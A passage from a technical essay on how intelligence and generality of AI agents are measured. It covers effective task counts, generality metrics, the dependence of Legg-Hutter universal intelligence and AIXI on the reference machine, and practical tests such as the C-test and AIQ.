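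Both are special cases of Rényi entropy, a family of measures with a setting α. *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) describes it as the logarithm of an "effective support size". At α = 0, this size is the number of tasks with a weight above zero. Raising α makes small weights matter less. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary entropy, and setting it to 2 gives the sum of squares. As α goes to infinity, only the largest weight counts.

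| Weights | Effective number by entropy | By sum of squares | By largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight equal tasks | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5/9 on one of eight tasks, the rest shared equally | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 99% on one task, 1% shared equally by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ others | About 1,100 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

In the last row, a vast number of tasks share 1% of the weight. They raise the entropy-based effective number of tasks to over a thousand, although together they can change an agent's average by at most 0.01. The sum of squared weights is therefore a better measure of how much a few tasks determine the score.

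Effective numbers don't depend on *which* tasks have the weight. In the second row, the specialist draws level only if the heavy task is its favoured one. If 5/9 of the weight is on another task instead, the specialist averages 0.16.

### Why a finite list always dominates

As with environments, weights with a finite total put nearly all of it on finitely many tasks. Suppose the weights add up to 1. If we add them one task at a time, the running total approaches 1, so for any small amount ε it passes 1 − ε after finitely many tasks. The remaining tasks have a total weight below ε, and since scores lie between 0 and 1, they can't change an agent's average by more than ε.

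If tasks are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first seven have more than 99% of the total weight. An agent that has memorised perfect answers to those seven and scores 0 on the infinitely many others still has a weighted average score above 0.99.

The same argument applies to universal intelligence, because the Legg-Hutter weights add up to at most 1. For any tolerance, a finite set of environments determines every agent's score to within that tolerance. So although the measure includes infinitely many environments, all but a finite number have almost no effect on the score.

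That finite number may be enormous, and no program can find it for every tolerance. If a program could find, for every k, a position in the list of environments after which the remaining weights total less than 2⁻ᵏ, the next environment would have a complexity above k bits. But a short program could find that environment from k alone. For large k, this is the same contradiction that rules out a program for computing K.

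The two effective numbers also differ for Legg and Hutter's measure, which covers infinitely many effective tasks by entropy but finitely many by squares. Tadaki (2008) proved in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* that the weights 2⁻ᴷ for strings of bits have infinite entropy but a finite sum of squares, and Legg and Hutter weight the index numbers of their environments in the same way. If the simplest environment has a 10-bit program, the effective number by squares is at most about a million.

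Tadaki's proof relies on how slowly these weights shrink. A program can approximate them from below, and they are at least as large, up to a constant factor, as any other weights that a program can approximate from below. If the entropy were finite, multiplying each weight by its K and rescaling would give another set of weights with this property. But the new weights would exceed the old ones by a factor that grows without limit, which contradicts that bound. *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) proves that the entropy is still infinite if we make the weights computable by limiting the running time of programs.

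### A no-free-lunch theorem for uneven distributions

The worst-case no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning uses a problem in which all inputs are equally likely. Critics often object that real data are not like this, so Suzuki and Wang asked what happens if the effective number of inputs is limited.

Even if the effective number of inputs in a distribution is limited to 2n, every learner that sees no more than n examples does as badly on some such distribution and labelling as in the original no-free-lunch theorem. The proof picks 2n inputs, makes them equally likely, gives all others zero probability and applies that theorem.

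The bad distribution is therefore uneven only because it leaves some inputs out. The theorem shows that limiting the effective number to 2n can't by itself guarantee success with n examples, but some distributions with an effective number of 2n may need fewer. In the table's last row, the effective number by entropy is about 1,100. If those weights were the probabilities of inputs, a learner that only memorised its examples would almost certainly see the common input within the first five, and would then be wrong on at most 1% of new cases.

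Suzuki and Wang also prove a guarantee in the other direction, for any deterministic learner whose result doesn't depend on the order of its examples. The learner's error on new data will be close to its error on the training data if there are enough examples. The main term in the number required is proportional to the effective number, and the size of the model doesn't affect it. This gives a possible reason why models generalise badly from data with random labels. If each label is one of ten, chosen at random, there are ten times as many effective pairs of input and label. But Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the result can't explain the success of real systems, because estimating the Rényi entropy takes at least as much data as learning does. The guarantee is also empty in cases they call "pathological", where the entropy is infinite, as it is for universal weights.

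These results concern the inputs within one task, but they also bear on the choice of weights over tasks if we treat each task as an input and the right response to it as the label. An agent that has practised half of a set of equally weighted tasks then has no guarantee of doing well on the other half, unless the tasks have something in common. But if the effective number of tasks is small, an agent may be able to practise nearly all the tasks that carry much weight, and a high score would be weak evidence of generality.

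### Can a small shift destroy generality?

The task weights in a test will rarely match those in use, so a measure's sensitivity to small changes in the weights matters. Majumdar claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution of tasks can destroy an agent's generality. In his framework, an agent counts as an artificial general intelligence only if it satisfies nine axioms, including ones on adapting to new tasks, using tools and staying within constraints. The breadth axiom sets a pass mark and a permitted failure rate. For example, an agent might have to score at least 0.5 on tasks that make up 95% of the weight. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cites a simpler definition of this type, in which generality is the range of tasks where a system reaches a target level of performance.

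Majumdar measures the size of a shift by total variation distance, which is the share of the weight that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In his proof, he picks a task that the agent fails and moves weight onto it until the failure rate breaks the axiom. To be sure of breaking it, he has to move more weight than the permitted failure rate. If the axiom permits failures on 5% of the weight, the shift has to be larger than 5%, so the theorem doesn't establish the claim about arbitrarily small shifts.

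Whether a smaller shift is enough to make an agent fail the axiom depends on the agent's margin. An agent that fails on 2% of the weight when the limit is 5% will still satisfy the axiom after any shift of up to 3%. An agent exactly at the limit can lose its status after a tiny shift, as with any pass mark.

An average has no such edge, so small errors in the weights change it only slightly. If scores lie between 0 and 1, moving 2% of the weight changes an agent's average by at most 0.02, which happens when the weight moves between tasks with a score of 1 and tasks with a score of 0. The gap between two agents can change by at most 0.04, since one average may rise while the other falls. Larger changes can still reverse a ranking, but in the example with eight tasks, starting from equal weights, we would have to move 43% of the weight onto the favoured task before the specialist caught up.

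Majumdar also proves that an agent's lowest average over all possible distributions is its score on its worst task, because a distribution can put all its weight on that task. He takes the result to show that no claim of general intelligence can be independent of the distribution. But the result also provides such a claim, which is well defined and true: the generalist averages at least 0.6 under every distribution over the eight tasks. Few agents can guarantee a similar minimum over a large set of tasks, and no agent can guarantee more than 0.5 if the set contains a task and its twin.

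The framework's robustness axiom lets an agent do worse on a small share of tasks when someone alters them, for instance by rewording. Majumdar's theorem against universal robustness treats any loss beyond the tolerance, on any share of tasks, as a violation, so it holds only if the permitted share is zero. He also uses a known result that the expected gap between an agent's average on n practice tasks and its average on new ones is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information the agent has absorbed from the practice tasks. A small I makes this gap small, so the bound implies that success in practice is then good evidence of transfer, whereas Majumdar concludes that it is poor evidence.

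### Worst cases, quantiles and stricter averages

An average lets a high score on one task make up for a low score on another. Using the worst score instead prevents this, but as Majumdar points out, adding a single hostile task can then determine the whole result. A compromise is to use a quantile, such as the highest score that an agent reaches on tasks carrying 90% of the weight, so that the worst 10% of results don't count.

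*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses a family of averages that become stricter as a parameter p falls. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. This gives the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, the harmonic mean at p = −1, and the lowest score as p approaches −∞. The table applies these averages to the specialist. The generalist gets 0.6 under all of them.

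| Rule | Specialist's score at equal weights | Weight of the favoured task at which the specialist draws level or moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Geometric mean | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Quantile, ignoring the worst 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Worst score | 0.10 | 1 |

The stricter averages move the point at which the ranking flips, but they still depend on the weights. The quantile is also much more sensitive than the ordinary average to small changes in the weights. If the favoured task's weight falls from 0.91 to 0.89, the specialist's quantile drops from 1.0 to 0.1, while its average drops only from 0.92 to 0.90.

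Fourati applied these averages to published scores for OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 in ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning and memory. The ordinary average was 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0. Fourati considers the worst score too insensitive to be practical, since it changes only when the weakest domain improves. He recommends averaging over all settings from p = −1 to p = 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24% and its predecessor GPT-4 a score of 7%.

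GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The 16% figure uses a floor of one millionth of full marks. A floor of 1% would have given about 40%. The stricter averages expose a serious weakness that the ordinary average hides, but their exact values depend heavily on the choice of floor, which has nothing to do with the model.

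These rules also change what counts as a good combination of agents. Suppose one agent scores 1 on the first of two tasks and 0 on the second, and another does the reverse. An agent that picks one of them by coin flip has an expected score of 0.5 on each task. Its equally weighted average equals theirs, but its worst expected score is 0.5 rather than 0. The earlier result that a mixture never beats its best member therefore applies to weighted sums but not to the worst score.

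### Separating generality from capability

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, replaced the single score with two numbers, one for capability and one for generality. They argue that any agent with limited resources will fail at some level of difficulty, so a general agent is one that succeeds at all tasks up to that level. By this definition, a simple assistant could be fully general without being very capable.

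Their method starts with a measure of difficulty, h, such as the number of items to remember. The agent's average score at each difficulty, ψ(h), gives a curve. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. To see how far the successes extend towards harder tasks, they multiply each score by its difficulty and add up the results:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S. For a given capability Ψ, M is smallest when the agent gets everything right up to some difficulty and nothing right beyond it. Then M = Ψ²/2, so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Here are three agents with equal capability on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

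| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect up to difficulty 5, then 0 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Scores 0.5 at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Scores 0 up to difficulty 5, then perfect | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

An ordinary average would give all three agents the same score if the tasks were spread evenly across the difficulties. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version that runs from +1 for the agent that solves the easier half to −1 for the one that solves the harder half. An agent that does equally well at every difficulty gets 0.

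This idea of generality differs from the one in the example with eight tasks. Suppose those tasks fill equal steps on a difficulty scale from 0 to 8. The generalist's spread is 3.9. The specialist's spread is only 2.1 if its favoured task is the easiest, so it counts as more general than the generalist, though it is much less capable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mark down flat curves because an agent with such a curve may be failing one kind of task at every difficulty. But an agent that got partial credit on every task, as the generalist does, would have the same curve.

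*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which proposed an earlier version of the metric, shows why generality should be measured alongside capability. An agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and one that is perfect up to difficulty 2 both have infinite generality, but the first solves everything the second solves and more, so no choice of weights can rank the second higher.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, likewise argue that an average can't distinguish agents that fail on easy tasks from those that fail on hard ones. They present their formula as following the 2021 metric, but it measures how far the difficulties of the tasks an agent solves lie from their mean, which makes it unsuitable for this purpose. In the table, the agent that solves only the easier half of the tasks and the one that solves only the harder half both get a generality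 of 0.31. An agent that solves only tasks between difficulties 9 and 10 gets 3.5, and so counts as far more general than either.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested whether capability and generality are correlated. Among 496 people who attempted 23 maze puzzles, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.03. About 13% had a generality below zero, meaning they tended to do better on the harder mazes. In a test of continuing letter series, two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the 48 people tested, because they solved some hard series and failed simple ones of other types. In an object-recognition test on people, macaques and neural networks, the correlation was 0.92, though the researchers warn that the narrow range of difficulties may have caused the high correlation.

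The results also depend on the measure of difficulty. For 419 programs that classified iris flowers, the correlation was −0.32 when difficulty meant the share of similar flowers that belonged to other species, and +0.11 when it meant the number of conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower.

Choosing a difficulty scale is also a way of choosing weights. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) shows that any weighted score can be split into an average within each level of difficulty and a weighting of the levels. When capability is measured as the area under the curve of score against difficulty, equal stretches of the scale get equal weight, however many tasks each contains. If one agent scores 1 up to difficulty 5, another scores 0.5 up to difficulty 9, and both score 0 beyond that, their capabilities are 5 and 4.5. Replacing each difficulty with its square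 keeps the tasks in the same order but changes the capabilities to 25 and 40.5, so the second agent now ranks higher.

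## How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

The Legg-Hutter weights depend on the choice of reference machine because they are calculated from program lengths, which vary between machines. The invariance theorem limits how much changing the machine can alter an environment's complexity, but even a ten-bit change alters the environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000. If one environment's weight rises by that factor and another's falls by it, their relative weight changes by a factor of about a million.

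Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, but one of the virtues they list for the measure is that it "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

### Two agents change places

The two-turn game is small enough to show this. On the machine described earlier, four of the 64 reward tables had 3-bit programs. In these four tables, each action gives the same reward in both turns. The policy that repeats its action after a reward scored 1.125, and the opposite policy scored 0.875.

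A second machine is identical except that its 3-bit programs swap the rewards for A and B after the first turn.

| First-turn rewards for A, B | Second-turn rewards for A, B | Repeat after reward, otherwise switch | Switch after reward, otherwise repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The 7-bit programs still give every policy an average of 1. The policy that repeats after a reward therefore scores ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 1 = 0.875 and its opposite scores 1.125, so their scores have swapped.

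The ranking reverses even though the machines are very similar. Swapping equal rewards has no effect, so only two of the four tables with short programs differ between the machines. The length of each table's shortest program changes by at most four bits, so the invariance theorem holds for these tables with a constant of four.

The first machine suits a world where a button that worked once will work again, while the second suits a game against someone who moves a coin to the other hand after each guess. We may believe the first kind of situation is more common, but that belief comes from experience, not from the lengths of programs.

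A less similar machine can make the ranking depend almost entirely on one environment. For any chosen environment, Hibbard constructs a universal machine on which the one-bit program 1 computes it, while every other working program begins with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment has weight 1/2, and lengthening the string makes the total weight of the others as small as we like. If the chosen environment is a game of chess, Deep Blue outranks the one-step learner.

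### Mixing an environment into a universal prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, investigate how much the choice of reference machine can change the ranking. They discount later rewards and rescale the total, so an agent's value is 1 if it gets the full reward on every turn and 0 if it never gets any. They also consider every universal prior that a program can approximate from below, which is equivalent to considering every universal machine. Wood and colleagues proved that such priors and universal machines produce the same class of predictions, as Young (2026) recounts in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*.

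Leike and Hutter rely on a lemma about mixing. If you multiply all the weights in a universal prior by 0.001 and then add 0.999 to the weight of any one environment, the result is another universal prior, because every environment still has a weight above zero and the total is still at most 1.

Suppose the favoured environment gives full reward forever if the agent's first action is A, and no reward ever if it is B. An agent that starts with A then scores above 0.999, and one that starts with B scores below 0.001. No deterministic agent can score in between, however it acts the rest of the time.

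The same trick works against AIXI. An AIXI agent with a fixed prior takes a particular first action. We can add to the scoring mixture an environment that gives no reward after that action and full reward after any other. If this environment has weight 0.99, the AIXI agent scores at most 0.01, while any agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter next suppose that only the first m turns matter, and build a machine on which all agents tie. When the agent has two possible actions, the machine reads the first m bits of every program as one bit per turn. If a turn's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program.

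For two turns, the switches can be 00, 01, 10 or 11. If the agent plays A and then A, the environment receives AA, AB, BA and BB with equal weight, and the same is true if the agent plays A and then B. Watching the results doesn't help, because the next switch is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever has happened so far. Every policy, including playing at random, is therefore optimal under this prior.

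Leike and Hutter's proof uses the version of the measure that Hibbard's similar construction needed, which adds up the weights of all the programs for each environment. Leike and Hutter consider the reference machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and stops working if the agent's lifetime increases.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy out of fear. Let π be any policy that a program can compute, and let ξ be the usual mixed environment. Leike and Hutter define another environment, ν, which behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν stops giving rewards forever, which they call going to hell. For a small positive number ε, the new prior is

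ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

With ε = 0.01, ν has 100 times the weight of ξ. While the agent follows π, both predict the same observations and rewards, so nothing that happens can change these odds. AIXI goes on giving ν a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99%. If it departs from π, it expects nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so

value of departing ≤ (1/1.01) × 0 + (0.01/1.01) × 1 ≈ 0.0099 < 0.01

Following π has the same value in ν as in ξ, so AIXI follows π for as long as it expects π to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward.

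Suppose one slot machine pays out 2% of the time and another pays out 90% of the time, and the policy π always plays the first. As long as AIXI expects the first machine to keep paying about 2% of the time, it never tries the second. Leike and Hutter give a similar example about predicting bits. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI still follows it and does worse than guessing by coin flip.

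In all these cases, AIXI can predict its own experience accurately. It learns how often the left machine pays, but it is wrong about what would happen if it played the right-hand machine, and it could correct that mistake only by playing that machine.

### Consequences for the measure

This construction works for every computable policy, so for any computable agent, there is a prior that makes AIXI closely imitate it. That includes agents with nearly the lowest possible score under some other prior. Leike and Hutter call this corollary "Some AIXIs are Stupid". AIXI's top rank holds only if AIXI and the measure use the same prior.

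With a suitable reference machine, any computable policy can score close to the maximum of 1, even a policy of doing nothing. The machine can give weight 0.99 to an environment that gives full reward as long as the agent follows the policy and no reward after it deviates. The policy then scores at least 0.99.

Pareto optimality doesn't require weights, but it can't rank agents over the set of all computable environments. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter show that *every* policy has it when the set includes all computable environments. If two deterministic agents act differently after some history, one computable environment reproduces that history, then gives full reward forever if the next action is the first agent's choice and nothing otherwise.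 Another environment does the same for the second agent. Each agent therefore does better than the other in one of these two environments.

Together with Hibbard's construction, this means that any ranking of two such agents can be reversed by giving enough weight to an environment where the lower-ranked one scores higher. For example, the one-step learner can't outrank Deep Blue on every universal machine if both are deterministic and their responses to some history differ.

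Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) attributes this subjectivity to the idea that intelligence is a property of software alone, since software affects the world only through whatever interprets it. It compares the Turing machine in these definitions to the pineal gland, which Descartes thought mediated between mind and body.

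Other recent work puts less emphasis on the problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI "nearly parameter-free", but adds that objective optimality guarantees are difficult to prove for such agents. Genewein and colleagues say that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice" because it has a basis in algorithmic information theory. That theory gives a reason for halving the weight with each extra bit, but not for choosing one universal machine over another. They do limit their claim of AIXI's optimality to expected reward *under this prior*.

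Leike and Hutter's results show that program length alone doesn't determine a ranking of agents, so anyone using the measure needs a reason to exclude bad reference machines. The results don't show that rankings differ often or by much between the machines people would ordinarily choose.

### Why prediction suffers less

Changing the machine does much less harm to a predictor. If one machine can run another's programs after a ten-bit translator, a Solomonoff predictor on the first machine loses at most ten more bits in total than one on the second. If the sequence follows a fixed program, the number of wrong predictions also has a finite limit, which changes only by a constant when the machine changes.

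A predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, so its mistakes get corrected, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its mistakes may go uncorrected. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. An intelligence score also counts rewards from the first turn, before the agent has had time to correct its mistakes.

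Even for predictors, the influence of the reference machine fades only as the sequence grows. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that for any short sequence and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. The chapter *Solomonoff induction* (2026) goes further and argues that there is no universal prior, which fits the common Bayesian view that inductive inferences are justified only relative to starting assumptions.

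*Realism about the external world* (2026) accepts this dependence on the reference machine and counts something as a prediction of its theory only if it is the same for every universal machine. Under this rule, a theory of prediction can still make predictions about long sequences. Applied to intelligence scores, the rule would not rank any two deterministic agents that act differently after some shared history.

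### Restricting the machine

Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the reference machine's state-symbol complexity, which depends on how many internal states and tape symbols it has. They expect that switching between simple machines would have little effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. They also report that the order of the simple agents on their ladder didn't change much across natural choices of machine. They prove neither claim, and counting states and symbols is only one way to measure a machine's simplicity.

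Another suggestion is to require short translators between the chosen machine and a standard one. As Leike and Hutter point out, the standard machine then has to be chosen instead. Their estimates also suggest that the requirement wouldn't exclude every bad machine. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the standard machine's programs with about seven extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the standard machine, π and ε, but this description can be short if π is "do nothing". The requirement is better at excluding the indifference machine, which needs an extra bit for every turn that matters.

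Hibbard's proposal sets a minimum program length, which prevents any single short program from dominating but can also remove the structure that made the measure useful. In the two-turn game, a minimum of four bits eliminates the short programs on both machines. Only the 64 equally weighted tables remain, so every policy gets the same score. Hibbard acknowledges that a definition of intelligence ultimately depends on the intuitions we get from using our minds in the physical world.

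### Averaging over machines

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to derive the right weights for the machines themselves. Suppose we have a natural-looking machine and a string s of a million coin tosses. A second machine prints s when given the program 0, and when a program starts with 1, it runs the rest as the first machine would. The first machine gives s a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, while the second gives it more than 1/2. The second machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the first, but the first needs about a million to imitate the second.

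This suggested to Müller that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine so that it imitated one machine after another. If the share of time spent on each machine settled to a fixed value, those values could serve as weights. With only the two machines above, the process would spend nearly all its time on the natural one.

The shares never settle when the walk covers all universal machines. Müller constructs an endless series of machines in which each simulates the next with a probability that rises quickly towards 1, so the walk can move along the series and never return. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

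Müller also gives a reason to expect every such attempt to fail. If we relabel all the strings that machines print, using any reversible rule that a program can carry out, a machine that favoured one string now favours another. The relations between machines are unchanged, so no method based on those relations can distinguish the two labellings. The two-turn game has the same ambiguity, because swapping the second-turn rewards in every table is a relabelling that turns one of our machines into the other.

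Young's hierarchical version of Solomonoff induction also assigns weights to universal machines, then updates the weights on data. He proves that the resulting class of priors is identical to the ordinary class of Solomonoff priors, so averaging over machines is equivalent to choosing a single machine. Young acknowledges that his method depends on the initial weights just as ordinary Solomonoff induction depends on the machine. He takes the proof as a partial answer to the question of which machines, if any, are natural, since assigning arbitrary weights to all machines can't produce a class with special advantages.

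### Symmetry between reward and punishment

Leike and Hutter asked what other properties a good machine should have. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) propose symmetry, which makes each environment as complex as its mirror image, where rewards and punishments are swapped. On such a machine, if an agent is changed to treat every reward as a punishment and vice versa, its score changes sign but not size. Agents that ignore rewards score 0 there, so doing nothing can no longer earn a high score.

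The condition is easy to satisfy. Given a suitable way of encoding environments, Alexander and Hutter can make any universal machine symmetric by starting each program with one of two keywords, one that runs the program as usual and one that reverses the rewards. The original machine's other biases remain. If chess had a short program on the original machine, winning at chess and losing at chess both have short programs on the symmetric one, and a chess computer that plays for whichever outcome brings rewards could still rank highest.

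Both machines in the two-turn game satisfy the condition if we replace the reward of 0 with −1. On the first machine, the policy that repeats its action after a reward then scores +0.25 and its opposite scores −0.25. The signs are reversed on the second machine. Capping total reward at 1 would halve these scores. Alexander and Hutter also describe machines on which renaming the actions makes no difference. Both machines here have that property, so neither symmetry is a reason to prefer one to the other.

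Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine could even be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants to measure chess intelligence can choose a machine on which chess-related environments are easy to program. This is a sensible use of the formula, but it means giving up a single universal score.

### Practice and exploration

Agents could also practise on sample environments before the test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) argues that very powerful agents such as AIXI would then score highly on any reference machine, but that the choice of machine would still matter for more limited agents.

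With the dogmatic prior, the kind of practice matters as well. If AIXI chooses its own actions during practice, it may never depart from π. If a trainer makes it depart once and it still gets a reward, ν's prediction was false and ν loses all its probability. But for any fixed amount of practice, we can choose a universal machine whose prior applies the threat only to departures after practice has ended, which makes the practice useless.

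Making the agent explore addresses the cause of the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. With the dogmatic prior above, the agent would ignore the threat after about one draw in a hundred. Leike and Hutter mention another agent, BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine.

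An agent can satisfy this guarantee by falling into a trap it can't escape, because it may be doing as well as possible from then on. BayesExp also has to try actions that, by its own estimates, are likely to be very harmful or dangerous. Exploration changes the agent rather than the measure, so a tester still has to choose a reference machine before comparing BayesExp with other agents.

### Updating the prior on data from our world

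The remaining proposal, from the forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, is to update the prior on data from our universe and use the posterior instead, at least when the aim is to predict how powerful an agent will be here. Legg and Hutter likewise say in their survey of tests that one can condition the complexity measure on world knowledge.

We can apply Young's method to the two-turn game. Suppose we are unsure which of the two machines generates the tables, and we see a complete table in which A yields 1 and B yields 0 in both turns. The first machine produces this table with probability 1/8 + 1/128 = 17/128, and the second with probability 1/128. Each such table multiplies the odds in favour of the first machine by 17, so five of them would overcome initial odds of a million to one against it.

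Ebtekar and colleagues keep the machine separate from the knowledge that each user supplies to it. They recommend that everyone agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice that people can converge on because it stands out. They say the specific choice matters little as long as the minimal machine is a good one. But their results are about prediction. Two testers who supplied different knowledge to the machine could still rank the same agents differently.

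*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a language model as the reference machine. A program is then a prompt in ordinary language, and its length is the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's probabilities. The prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is short on this machine, whereas a minimal Turing machine would need a program that contained the list. Hernández-Orallo uses these lengths, together with running time, to measure the difficulty of test questions rather than to weight environments. He describes the method as fixing the representations to human culture, which makes the reference machine recognisably human instead of arbitrary.

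Data can't remove every bias in a prior, because they include only the results of actions people have taken. A prior that predicts disaster the first time anyone takes some untried action fits all past data just as well as a prior that doesn't.

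## Turning the definition into a test

No one can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, even after choosing a reference machine, because no program can compute the weights and there are infinitely many environments to test, each of which can go on forever. Some programs never halt, so an agent could wait endlessly for its next reward, and no general method can identify all such programs in advance. There is also no reliable way to check that a program keeps its total reward within Legg and Hutter's limit of 1.

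A practical test has to replace each of these with something finite, and the replacements can change what the test measures.

### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado developed the C-test in 1998, before Legg and Hutter published their definition. It asks people to continue series of letters. A computer generates the series and grades each one by its complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give these examples:

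| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |

In the first series, each letter is three places after the one before. The second alternates between two series, one that goes backwards (a, z, y, x) and one that goes forwards in steps of two (a, c, e). The next letter belongs to the forward series.

The C-test replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a version by Leonid Levin that also counts running time:

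Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }

Suppose one program prints a series using 20 bits and 1,024 steps, and another uses 25 bits and 8 steps. Adding each program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its steps gives totals of 30 and 28, so the complexity of the series is at most 28. To find the exact value, we need only try programs of up to 28 bits and run each for up to 2²⁸ steps, because any longer or slower program has a total above 28. The search is therefore finite even though some programs never halt, but it still takes a lot of computation. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running over 2 trillion programs.

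Any series, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, can be continued in many ways. The C-test therefore uses only series whose simplest pattern fits every letter and has no alternative pattern of similar complexity. This reduces but doesn't remove the correct answer's dependence on the reference machine.

People's C-test scores correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test covers only part of intelligence. The correlation doesn't carry over to machines, because a program written to continue series may be able to do none of the other things that people who are good at continuing series tend to do well. The C-test also can't test exploration or planning, because nothing the candidate does affects what comes next.

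### Sampling programs at random

Legg and Joel Veness designed a test with actions, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, which they describe in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. It avoids calculating complexity at all. Its reference machine runs BF, a minimal programming language with eight instructions for moving along a tape, changing the symbol there, reading, writing and looping. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. The test works as follows:

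1. Draw random symbols until the symbol that ends a program comes up. Delete pointless code, such as a plus followed by a minus, and discard any program that lacks an instruction to read or one to write.
2. Draw a random bit to decide whether to reverse the sign of every reward.
3. On each turn, put the agent's recent actions on the input tape and run the program. Its first output symbol, rescaled to lie between −100 and 100, is the reward. The next is the observation.
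4. Discard the program if it takes more than 1,000 steps on any turn.
5. After a fixed number of turns, record the agent's average reward.
6. Repeat with new programs and average the results.

With N programs, the score is

AIQ(π) = (1/N) Σ V(π, pᵢ)

The formula contains no weights because drawing programs at random already weights the environments. Each extra symbol reduces a program's chance of being drawn by a constant factor. All the programs that produce an environment contribute to its weight, not just the shortest.

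One of the shortest environments is a program that reads one symbol and writes it out again, which gives the agent its own action as a reward. If the actions are numbered 0 to 4, the agent should always choose 4, or always 0 if the random bit has reversed the rewards. That bit also ensures that an agent acting at random has an expected score of 0.

The step limit does not distinguish between programs that never halt and programs that are just slow. About 90% of programs stay within the limit, partly because the machine ends the turn when a program tries to write too many symbols. Raising the limit had no measurable effect on the scores. The interaction ends after a fixed number of turns, so the cap on total reward is unnecessary.

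### Reducing the noise

Halving the error of an AIQ estimate by sampling alone takes four times as many programs. Legg and Veness therefore sort programs into groups by features such as length, and run more programs from the groups that contribute most to the error. The best number for each group is proportional to the group's probability multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose short programs have a probability of 80% and a standard deviation of 10, and long programs have a probability of 20% and a standard deviation of 60. The products are 8 and 12, so 60% of the runs should use long programs. The test then weights each group's average by the group's original probability, so the expected score doesn't change. This sampling method made the test about four times as efficient.

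Two agents being compared run on the same programs, so that neither benefits from an easier sample. Each agent also runs on every program twice, once with the rewards reversed, which improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5 for most agents.

### How the agents ranked

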